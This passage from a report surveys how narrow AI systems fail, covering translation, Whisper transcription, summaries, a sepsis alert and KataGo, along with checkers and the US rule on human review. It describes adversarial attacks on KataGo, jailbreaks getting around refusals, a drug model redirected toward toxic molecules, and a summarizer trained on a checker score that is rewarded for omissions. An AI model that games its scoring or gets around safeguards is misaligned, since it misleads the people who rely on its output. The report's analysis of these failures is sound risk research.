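The competition also suggests that a checker becomes less reliable when developers optimize against it. Some of the translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on automatic measures. When the organizers left those systems out, agreement with human raters rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET, a popular measure and a likely target of such tuning, but hardly changed for GPT-4.1. The organizers warn developers not to evaluate a translator with any measure used in training it.

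In 2026 the competition added a task close to the hospital's problem. Checkers in WMT26 (2026) answer yes or no to whether a translation is free of errors, so that users can publish the error-free ones without further review. A translation counts as error-free if human raters score it at least 85 and mark no errors.

One entry, described by Garland and Berger (2026) in *Pterodactyl*, uses GPT-5.4 to score each translation and accepts those above a threshold. The best threshold can vary between sets of texts, so they preferred a design that still works if the threshold is slightly off. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made their own test data by removing words, adding words and introducing similar faults in 1,000 texts. Such faults are probably easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Hospitals would have the same difficulty testing a checker for a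 language none of their staff can read.

Good checkers no longer have to be large. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the WMT26 findings under the title "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank translation systems very well. Hospitals could run a model of that size on their own computers, without sending patients' texts to an outside company. These models can also mark and correct individual errors, but in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out that researchers have no established way to measure how well a checker locates errors.

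### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

Source checks for summaries usually split the summary into sentences or smaller claims and test whether the source entails each one. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model for this, with 770 million parameters. It was trained on realistic claims with subtle factual errors, generated by GPT-4, and learned to check every fact in a sentence and to combine information from several parts of the source. It was as accurate as GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost, which makes it cheap enough to run on every summary. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, so matching its accuracy is no longer a high standard.

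Such a checker looks for claims that the source doesn't support. If a summary has n claims, its score is

support = number of claims that the source entails / n

Suppose a patient's record mentions a good recovery, a discharge on Friday and a severe penicillin allergy. The summary "Recovered well, home on Friday" scores 2/2. Adding the allergy makes the score 3/3, which is no higher, and adding it with the wrong drug lowers the score to 2/3. Training a summarizer on this score therefore rewards it for leaving out anything it might get wrong.

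A checker that examines one claim at a time misses shifts of emphasis for a similar reason. A summary might read, "The patient started the new drug on Monday. The patient had a seizure on Tuesday." Both sentences may be true, but if the record also describes ten years of regular seizures, the summary wrongly suggests that the drug caused this one.

Omitting a whole fact leaves the remaining claims true, but omitting a condition makes a claim too broad for the source to support. For example, the translation says that children get into the zoo free with ID, but according to the zoo's website, the offer applies only on their birthdays. A good source check would reject that translation.

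A source should entail each sentence of its translation. The translation should also entail each sentence of the source, because it should contain everything the source does. Checking this second direction can catch missing facts. For a summary, the same check would flag nearly every sentence of the source, so someone has to decide which omissions matter.

A narrower task makes it easier to decide what to check for. The developer of a tool that only summarizes discharge records can list the items every summary must include, such as allergies, medicines and the date of the next appointment. Software can then check each summary for those items, but it won't notice if the summary omits an important fact that isn't on the list.

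### When two models share their mistakes

Many of these checks use one language model to judge another, and they work best if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model errs on 2 percent of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of inputs. If the second model instead repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 1 percent of inputs, which is 25 times as many, even though each model is as accurate as before.

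Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of inputs on which both err = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two error rates of 2 percent, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between the errors | Both wrong, out of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.38 | 78 |
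| 0.46 | 94 |
| 0.49 | 100 |

Measured correlations between language models fall in this range. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when 15 open models judged whether statements were true. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found averages of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions, using 15 models from nine developers. These models erred much more than 2 percent of the time, so the table is only a rough guide to an easier task. But the table shows that even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of independence.

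Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

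More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges gave weaker models too much credit because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They also gave too little credit to models better than themselves. This is a problem for anyone hoping to check a strong system with a weaker one.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

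Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 percent. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong answer keys, and 17 is a small number. Even so, correlations between pairs can understate how often all the models in a panel fail together.

Choosing a checker from another company helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their written answers, the correlation between two models' judgments was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent between them, but with another way of reading the judgments it was slightly higher between families. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than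 whether they came from the same family.

Changing how the checker works might help more. *Theoria* (2026) compares three ways of verifying informal reasoning and finds that they mostly failed on different problems. At least one method was right on 13 of the 15 problems that caused any errors. Fifteen problems are too few to settle the matter, and results elsewhere are less encouraging. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote two specifications of the same program in different formal languages so that their mistakes might differ. On one test, when both specifications were wrong, they agreed in 25.2 percent of cases if written in the same language and 21.9 percent if written in different ones. On another test, using different languages lowered the share from 10.1 to 5.7 percent.

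A short program that compares the doses in an English leaflet with those in the Vietnamese one is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model, because it works in a completely different way. But it can't check the rest of the text.

### When the task is not fixed in advance

Some of these checks depend on knowing the task, while others work for almost any request.

| Check | Translator or summarizer | Open-ended assistant |
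|---|---|---|
| Change the input | One rule can cover every input | Rewording a request shouldn't change the substance of the answer, but most other changes have no predictable effect |
| Sample several answers | Finds unstable errors | Also works for factual questions, but good advice can vary |
| Apply logical rules | Suits scores and forecasts better than text | Someone has to find related questions whose answers constrain each other |
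| Compare with the source | A source is always available | Works only if the request comes with a source |
| Ask a second model | Developers can measure its error rate on the task | Its error rate on a new kind of request is unknown |

Sampling transfers best to new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked on them without any examples from those subjects. But if a company asks an assistant ten times whether to merge with a rival, the arguments could differ and all be reasonable, or the recommendations could agree because they rest on the same mistake. Sampling also has to happen before the assistant acts, so that it doesn't send ten emails just to check whether they agree.

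Logical rules can still expose some bad advice. If the assistant says the merger has a 60 percent chance of doubling profits, it should give at least a 60 percent chance that profits will rise. But someone has to think of asking about the chance of any rise, and the next request will need a different question.

Comparison with a source loses the most usefulness when the task is broad, such as recommending whether two companies should merge. If a company supplies its accounts, software can check whether they support the figures in the recommendation, but it can't use them to check whether the two companies will work well together.

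A user can recover some of these checks by splitting a broad request into narrower ones. When the hospital's assistant translates a leaflet and emails it to the family, the translation can go through the same checks as a dedicated translator's output. An ordinary program can compare the email address with the one in the child's record and hold the message if they differ.

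## How narrow models fail in use

Most recorded failures of narrow systems are ordinary errors, not attacks or deliberate misuse. Vendors rarely publish error rates from real use, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, journalists and a few hospitals that reviewed their own records.

### Translation

Early studies of hallucination in neural translators looked at output that had nothing to do with the source text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018) showed that adding a single word to a sentence could make a translator produce fluent text about something else. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 language pairs and found such failures mostly where training data were scarce. Some of the invented text was toxic, which they traced to the training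 data.

Later work often uses a wider definition of hallucination. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any translation that the source doesn't entail. Translating "twice a day" as "every two days" in a leaflet is a hallucination by that definition, though most people would call it a mistranslation. Readers therefore can't compare rates from different studies without checking what each one counted.

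Training can remove many of the gross failures. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers had a model translate large amounts of text, used an automatic detector to find hallucinated translations, and trained the model to avoid them. They report 96 percent fewer hallucinations on average across five language pairs. But the detector scores the overall similarity in meaning between source and translation from 1 to 5, so a translation about the wrong subject gets a low score, while one with a single changed dose may still get a high one.

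Clinical tests come closer to what a hospital needs to know. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) put 100 sets of emergency department instructions through Google Translate. It translated 92 percent of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. About 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested it on seven languages and found that it preserved the meaning in 94 percent of the Spanish translations but only 55 percent of the Armenian ones. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction for treating pain.

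Machine translators have changed a great deal since then, but the Seattle hospital's 2025 study still found translations into Somali far less reliable than those into Spanish. A single error rate across all languages would hide this gap. Because these studies graded texts and did not follow patients, they show only how often a translation could have hurt someone.

### Transcription

OpenAI's Whisper converts speech to text in 99 languages. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. Whisper is accurate on most speech but sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke.

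In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper for invented text on 13,140 short recordings from an archive of interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, then hand-checked those where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript.

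The study found invented passages in Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. In one recording, the speaker talks about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Other transcripts ended with thanks for watching or the address of a website nobody had mentioned. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

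Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of the invented passages harmful. These portrayed violence, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. The harm was potential, since the recordings were research interviews and nobody acted on the transcripts. In a court record or a patient's file, the same sentences would look like the speaker's own words.

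Inventions occurred in 1.7 percent of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2 percent of the control group's. The researchers suspected that long pauses were the cause, because 41 percent of the aphasia recordings' duration contained no speech, compared with 15 percent of the control group's. Pauses are probably only part of the explanation, because in the researchers' statistical model a difference of that size raises the odds of an invention by about 28 percent, while the observed odds were more than 40 percent higher for speakers with aphasia.

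Whisper improved that year. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. But that comparison overstates the improvement because it includes only recordings where the old version had failed. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one new case of invented text. That rate implies about 50 new cases in the whole collection, although one case is far too few for a reliable estimate.

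The comparison with competitors has the same weakness, because the researchers had selected the 187 recordings for Whisper's failures on them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text on those recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three more recent systems from other developers also invented text, for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise. A service can also be unfair without inventing text. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six services using transcripts from October 2023. For all six, the share of words they got wrong was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for speakers without it.

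Several teams have since tested Whisper on audio without speech, where the correct output is no text. Their figures for large-v3 vary widely.

| Source of the figure | Audio | Clips for which large-v3 wrote something |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues (2025) | Various non-speech sounds | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli, counting only words | Quiet rooms | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli, counting any output, even a period | Quiet rooms | 100% |
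| Aparin and colleagues (2026) | Various non-speech sounds | 86.9% |
| *Calm-Whisper* (2025) | City sounds | 99.97% |

The first figure comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The figures vary partly because of which sounds were used and whether a stray period counted as a hallucination. They don't contradict the 1.4 percent, because that came from recordings of people talking. These figures matter most for long recordings with gaps in speech, such as a consultation in which the doctor examines the patient in silence.

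Design affects how often a speech recognizer invents text. *Calm-Whisper* reports that an older type of recognizer wrote text for only 13.5 percent of the clips on which Whisper failed. Whisper's second half works like a language model and continues with likely words when the audio provides little information. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the network's internal signals cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 87 to 27 percent but slightly increased errors on real speech.

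Some repairs stop a model from inventing words but make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that another team had trained partly on audio without speech. It wrote words on 17 percent of the quiet clips, but recovered just 41 percent of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70 percent for large-v3. It had learned to write less whether or not anyone was speaking. Zolkepli instead trained on silent clips together with recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4 percent of the quiet clips and recovered 83 percent of the phrases, but it still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without voices.

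A single invented sentence in a transcript can be painful to read. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations. In one, a woman describes her mother's death, and the transcript has her mourning "my wife, whom I loved so much".

### Summaries

Apple's notification summaries are the best-known failure of a narrow summarizer. The feature condensed phone alerts into a line or two. In December 2024 it condensed BBC alerts into the false report that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 it produced a summary saying Luke Littler had won the darts world championship, although the final had not yet taken place. The summaries appeared beside the BBC's logo, so they misled readers about both the news and its source. After the BBC complained, Apple suspended summaries for news apps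 that month, and later restored them with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning. Nobody outside Apple knows how many summaries were correct, so these incidents don't give an error rate.

Errors in summaries of research are harder to notice. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the original texts. For example, a summary might change "the drug worked in these patients" to "the drug works". Some models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries. The odds of overgeneralization were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer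 models generally did worse than older ones.

The study tested general assistants on a narrow job, so it doesn't show how a dedicated summarizer would perform. Still, a doctor who reads only an overgeneralized summary would have no reason to ask which patients the researchers had studied.

Doctors increasingly rely on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Scribes both transcribe and summarize, and an error in either step can end up in the patient's record. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The transcript could have been fully accurate, because the error was in treating the first suggestion as the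 final decision.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports that clinicians who checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of them and omissions at a rate of 3.45 percent. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination at this hallucination rate. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a company that sells an AI scribe for clinicians, and the notes came from experiments rather than clinics.

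Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in the output of AI scribes. Twenty-seven of these products were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

### A hospital alarm and a Go program

Narrow systems that produce no language can fail just as badly. Epic, which sells medical record software, offered hospitals a model that estimates whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model outputs a single score, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

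Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers evaluated the model at a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
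| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. It gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported and the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated with antibiotics in time. The study doesn't show that the misses killed anyone, since doctors could recognize sepsis without an alert.

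*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, identifies one likely cause of the failure of Epic's sepsis model. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is a strong sign of sepsis because it shows that a doctor already suspected an infection, but on a ward it comes too late to be useful. The model could therefore do well in Epic's own tests while failing to warn doctors about cases they hadn't noticed, which was its purpose. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

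The Go program KataGo is about as narrow as a system can be. It learned by playing against itself, has never seen any text, and plays far better than any human. Go also has exact rules for deciding who won. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games at superhuman settings, even though the opponent would lose to human amateurs. It won by letting KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

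KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair as well as repeated training against new attackers and a different network design. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but every repaired program lost to attackers trained against it, mostly through variations on the same trick.

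The Go model KataGo had no leftover general abilities, a precise specification and practically unlimited practice, yet it had a blind spot that ordinary play would almost never reveal. The result of a game can be checked exactly, but this was of little help because the check comes only when the game is over. Losing at Go harms nobody, but a translation model with a similar blind spot would do well on every normal test and fail on inputs that someone had searched for.

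### Specialized and general models compared

A fair test of narrowness would compare a specialized model with the general model it came from, on the same inputs. Translation research has come closest to this. Across 55 language pairs, the specialized TranslateGemma models got better automatic scores than the original Gemma 3 models at every size, and the 12-billion-parameter translator beat the 27-billion-parameter general model. Automatic scores had also guided the training, so the human ratings are stronger evidence. Professional translators preferred the specialized model in most of the ten language pairs tested. The two models were about even for German, and the specialized model was worse from Japanese into English because it got more names wrong.

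Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with Tower, a family of translation models built from Meta's Llama 2. Their 13-billion-parameter model translated better than the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Tower was trained on another 20 billion tokens of text in ten languages, so part of its advantage came from extra knowledge rather than specialization.

Specialized models also compete for customers with much larger general ones. Human raters at the WMT translation competition put a general model in the top group for most language pairs in both 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In both years, specialized entries did better in the automatic rankings than with the human raters. The general models were probably many times larger, so these results show which product translates best, but not whether specialization helps.

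A fair comparison in speech recognition had a less favorable result. Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper fine-tuned for Malay alongside the models they came from.

| Measure | Whisper large-v2 | Tuned for Malay | Whisper turbo | Tuned for Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words on non-speech sounds | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Word errors, Malaysian speech | 35.4% | 42.3% | 31.8% | 60.7% |
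| Word errors, clear English speech | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Character errors, typical language of 58 | 10% | 105% | 8% | 126% |

The error rates can exceed 100 percent because a transcript may contain more wrong text than there was speech. Both tuned models invented less text, but they became useless in most other languages. More surprisingly, they also did worse on Malaysian speech. Malaysians often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in a single sentence, so a model that has lost its other languages may be unable to do part of its intended job. Anyone who tested the first tuned model only in English would have missed these failures, because it scored well there.

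There is no equally fair comparison for summaries. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models fine-tuned for summarization. But GPT-3 was hundreds of times larger than some of those models, and the fine-tuned models had learned from mediocre summaries. The result doesn't show whether training a current assistant only to summarize would make its summaries more or less faithful.

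In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC report that journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20 percent. These rates don't measure how often Apple's feature made errors, because the assistants had to find sources, decide which ones to trust and write an answer, while Apple's feature only had to shorten the text it received.

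### Why checkable output goes unchecked

Many of these errors would have been easy for someone who reads the target language to catch. Anyone who reads Armenian would notice an anti-tank missile in a list of painkillers. But people who can read both languages seldom need a translator. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that about 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English. When one of them receives a machine-translated leaflet, usually neither the patient nor the nurse can read both versions to check the translation.

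Readers can check a summary against the original, but they choose not to because they use summaries to avoid reading the original. Checking every summary would take longer than having none. Users of Apple's alert summaries could have tapped each alert to read the full headline, but false summaries caused trouble because the feature was meant to spare people that step.

A reader can check a transcript by listening to the recording again, if it still exists, but this takes as long as the original conversation. An Associated Press investigation into text made up by Whisper, published in Fortune (2024), described a medical scribe built on Whisper that erased the audio for data safety reasons. Without the audio, a doctor can check the note only against memory.

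The researchers who measured these error rates used bilingual graders, human transcripts, or the later records of thousands of patients, which ordinary users lack. The errors also read as smoothly as the surrounding text, so the wording gives users no reason to check it. A vendor's claim that the output can be checked is not evidence that anyone checks it.

### The US rule on human review

American law requires a check in one of these cases. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals and other health programs that receive federal money must give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a "qualified human translator" to review a machine translation if any of the following is true:

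- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the research on machine translation before proposing the rule. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department said every study had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Machine translation has improved since those studies, at least in widely used languages, but the rule makes no exception for better software or for particular languages.

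The reviewer must be a qualified translator. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organizations, explains that a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, be able to translate accurately, including any specialized vocabulary, and follow professional ethics. Bilingual employees don't qualify just by saying they speak the language. In effect, the rule requires someone who could have written the translation. The software may save that person time, but it doesn't remove the need to find a qualified Somali translator.

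The letter allows delayed review only when an ambulance crew has no other way to communicate. The crew may then use machine translation at once and have a translator check it as soon as practicable. For texts that don't need review, the letter recommends warning patients about possible errors. The letter is guidance and is not binding.

Lawyers see gaps in the rule. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, writes that many health documents probably meet at least one of the three conditions, so using AI translation without review may often break the rule. But the framework predates generative AI and doesn't clearly include or exclude it. Only months before its letter recommended warnings, HHS declined to require review of every machine translation or a notice whenever a provider uses one. The conditions depend on the text and its use, so choosing a dedicated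 translation tool over an assistant doesn't exempt a hospital.

The review requirement remains in force and was still in the code on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the ruling covers only provisions on gender identity. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced that it would no longer enforce Title VI, a related civil rights law, against policies that have unequal effects without intentional discrimination. That change concerns different regulations, and it is unclear whether it will affect how strictly HHS enforces the review of translations.

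States are adding their own rules. Nguyen reports that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications to patients if no human has reviewed them. A California bill, still pending in May 2026, would go beyond the federal rule by excluding unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of a translation.

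## Harm from correct outputs and from how outputs are used

A model can do its one task correctly and still cause harm, either because the task itself is harmful or because of how people or software use the output. Fewer errors and better checkers don't prevent these harms.

### Dangerous narrow tasks

Drug researchers use models that propose new molecules and predict how toxic each one is, so that chemists can avoid the harmful ones. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that such a model can search for toxic molecules just as well. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational details.

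The researchers never made or tested the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. The review concludes only that a model built for medicine is easy to redirect and that it then finds many candidate toxic molecules. Producing a weapon would also take materials, equipment and skill that the model doesn't provide.

Making this model narrower would not have prevented the misuse, because its legitimate job required the same ability to recognize toxic molecules. Chemists normally used the toxicity prediction as a safety check to reject candidates, but the researchers used it to find the most toxic ones.

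Protein design raises a similar problem, but an outside check already existed. People who want to make a protein can order the DNA that encodes it, and the companies that sell this DNA use software to screen orders for known dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this software would recognize dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. Thousands of the redesigned versions passed the screening. *The Paraphrase Project* explains that developers had not necessarily built the software to detect engineered sequences.

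The researchers worked with four DNA companies on the tests and updates to the software, which now detects such sequences much better. The number of sequences that got through doesn't show how many were dangerous, because a redesigned protein is dangerous only if it still works like the original.

The updated screening still has gaps. It looks for altered versions of known proteins, and in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert describes predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous as a significant future challenge. Someone might create a dangerous one by accident. Screening also covers only orders, so it can't stop people who have the equipment to make a protein themselves. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, a co-author of the study, points to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen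 their customers. Diggans says the goal is to have several layers of control.

### Biology models and assistants

The 2026 paper *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* uses "biological AI models" to mean models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences or images, instead of ordinary text. It warns that a model that helps researchers design antibodies against a virus could also help someone improve the virus. Predictions from these models increasingly replace slow laboratory work, including some animal experiments.

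A specialized model probably helps experts most, because the user has to know what to ask for, how to interpret the output and how to use it in a laboratory. A general assistant makes less precise predictions, but it can explain unfamiliar terms, plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed, so it is more useful to a beginner, who lacks these skills.

Developers also have different ways to limit misuse of assistants and protein models. An assistant can refuse a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, although jailbreaks sometimes get around this. A protein model may receive only a sequence or a structure, which looks the same whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. Removing dangerous biology from an assistant's training text doesn't affect a protein model that never learned from text. Developers of specialized models have to rely more on filtering the biological data,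 controlling access, and screening what people try to make.

An assistant that can operate a specialized model combines both risks, because a beginner no longer needs to know how to use the specialized model. A safety assessment that considered each model separately would miss the combined risk.

### How checks help attackers

In computer security, attackers often have a better checker than the people who use AI for honest work. Suppose a model's attempts to break into a program succeed 1 percent of the time. An attacker can try each one on a private copy of the program, and an attempt that works confirms itself by giving access. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 works is

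1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

An attacker can use a model that is right only 1 percent of the time, because the attacker loses little from each failure and can easily discard it. A translator that unreliable would be useless to a nurse, who couldn't tell which translations were right.

Defenders benefit from the same check. When someone reports a flaw, developers can run the attack to confirm it and again to test the repair. They can also search for flaws before releasing the program. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and a defender who finds none can't conclude that none exist. Formal proofs like Claude's can rule out some flaws, but only in the uses they cover.

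Some harmful outputs are hard for attackers to check. A fraudster can test a scam letter by counting the replies, but this takes days and may attract attention. Checking whether a molecule is as toxic as a model predicts requires a laboratory. This difficulty gives some protection against misuse in chemistry and biology, though more accurate predictions would weaken that protection.

### How checks speed up training

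Tasks with automatic checks are also the easiest to train models on, because software can score a model's attempts much faster than people can.

If a model solves a hard programming problem once in 1,000 tries, software can run 10,000 attempts through a set of tests and find about ten successes for the model to learn from. A person judging the attempts at five minutes each would need more than 800 hours to find those ten. This is a practical reason for Wei's prediction that AI will do best at tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

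Checkability lowers the risk from ordinary error, but it can raise the risk from misuse. A company that writes precise specifications and thorough tests to make its AI's output safer is also producing what it needs to train a more capable AI. In programming and mathematics, the resulting abilities are mostly useful, and errors are relatively easy to see. But a model can also be trained by having it attack a copy of a program, since the result shows whether the attack worked, and a model that gets better at finding flaws for defenders also gets better at finding them for attackers.

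### One translator in three places

The harm from an output also depends on where it goes. Suppose a customer's letter says "I did not receive the 5,000 euros", and a translation model leaves out "not". The table shows what might happen in three organizations that use the same model.

| Where the translation goes | Likely result | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk who knows the case | The clerk is confused and calls the customer | Good, because the rest of the letter no longer makes sense |
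| A court file | The sentence looks like an admission | Poor, unless somebody compares it with the original |
| An automatic payment system | The software marks the debt as paid and closes the case | None before the software acts |

The translator's parameters and output are identical in all three cases, so the organizations could not determine their risk by testing the translator alone.

A correct translation can cause harm when another program misreads it. Suppose a German supplier sends an invoice for 1,000 liters of diesel at "1,899 Euro per liter". German uses a comma as the decimal mark, so the translator correctly writes "1.899 euros per liter". The payment software, still set to German number formats, treats the period as a thousands separator and reads the price as 1,899 euros per liter. It pays 1,899,000 euros instead of 1,899, although an accountant would notice at once that the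 price per liter was far too high.

The translation was right, and the payment software would have read the original invoice correctly, so each program could pass all its own tests. The problem would show up only in a test that ran the two together on a price like this one.

### Long chains of steps

Combining many reliable parts can produce an unreliable whole even when they all use the same formats. Suppose a job takes twenty steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is

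0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

The table shows how quickly the chance falls as chains get longer.

| Each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Errors in real systems are rarely independent. If the same difficult inputs cause trouble at every step, the errors fall on fewer jobs, so more jobs succeed. With twenty steps that are each right 99 percent of the time, the share of jobs that succeed can range from 80 percent, if no two errors fall on the same job, to 99 percent, if every step fails on the same jobs.

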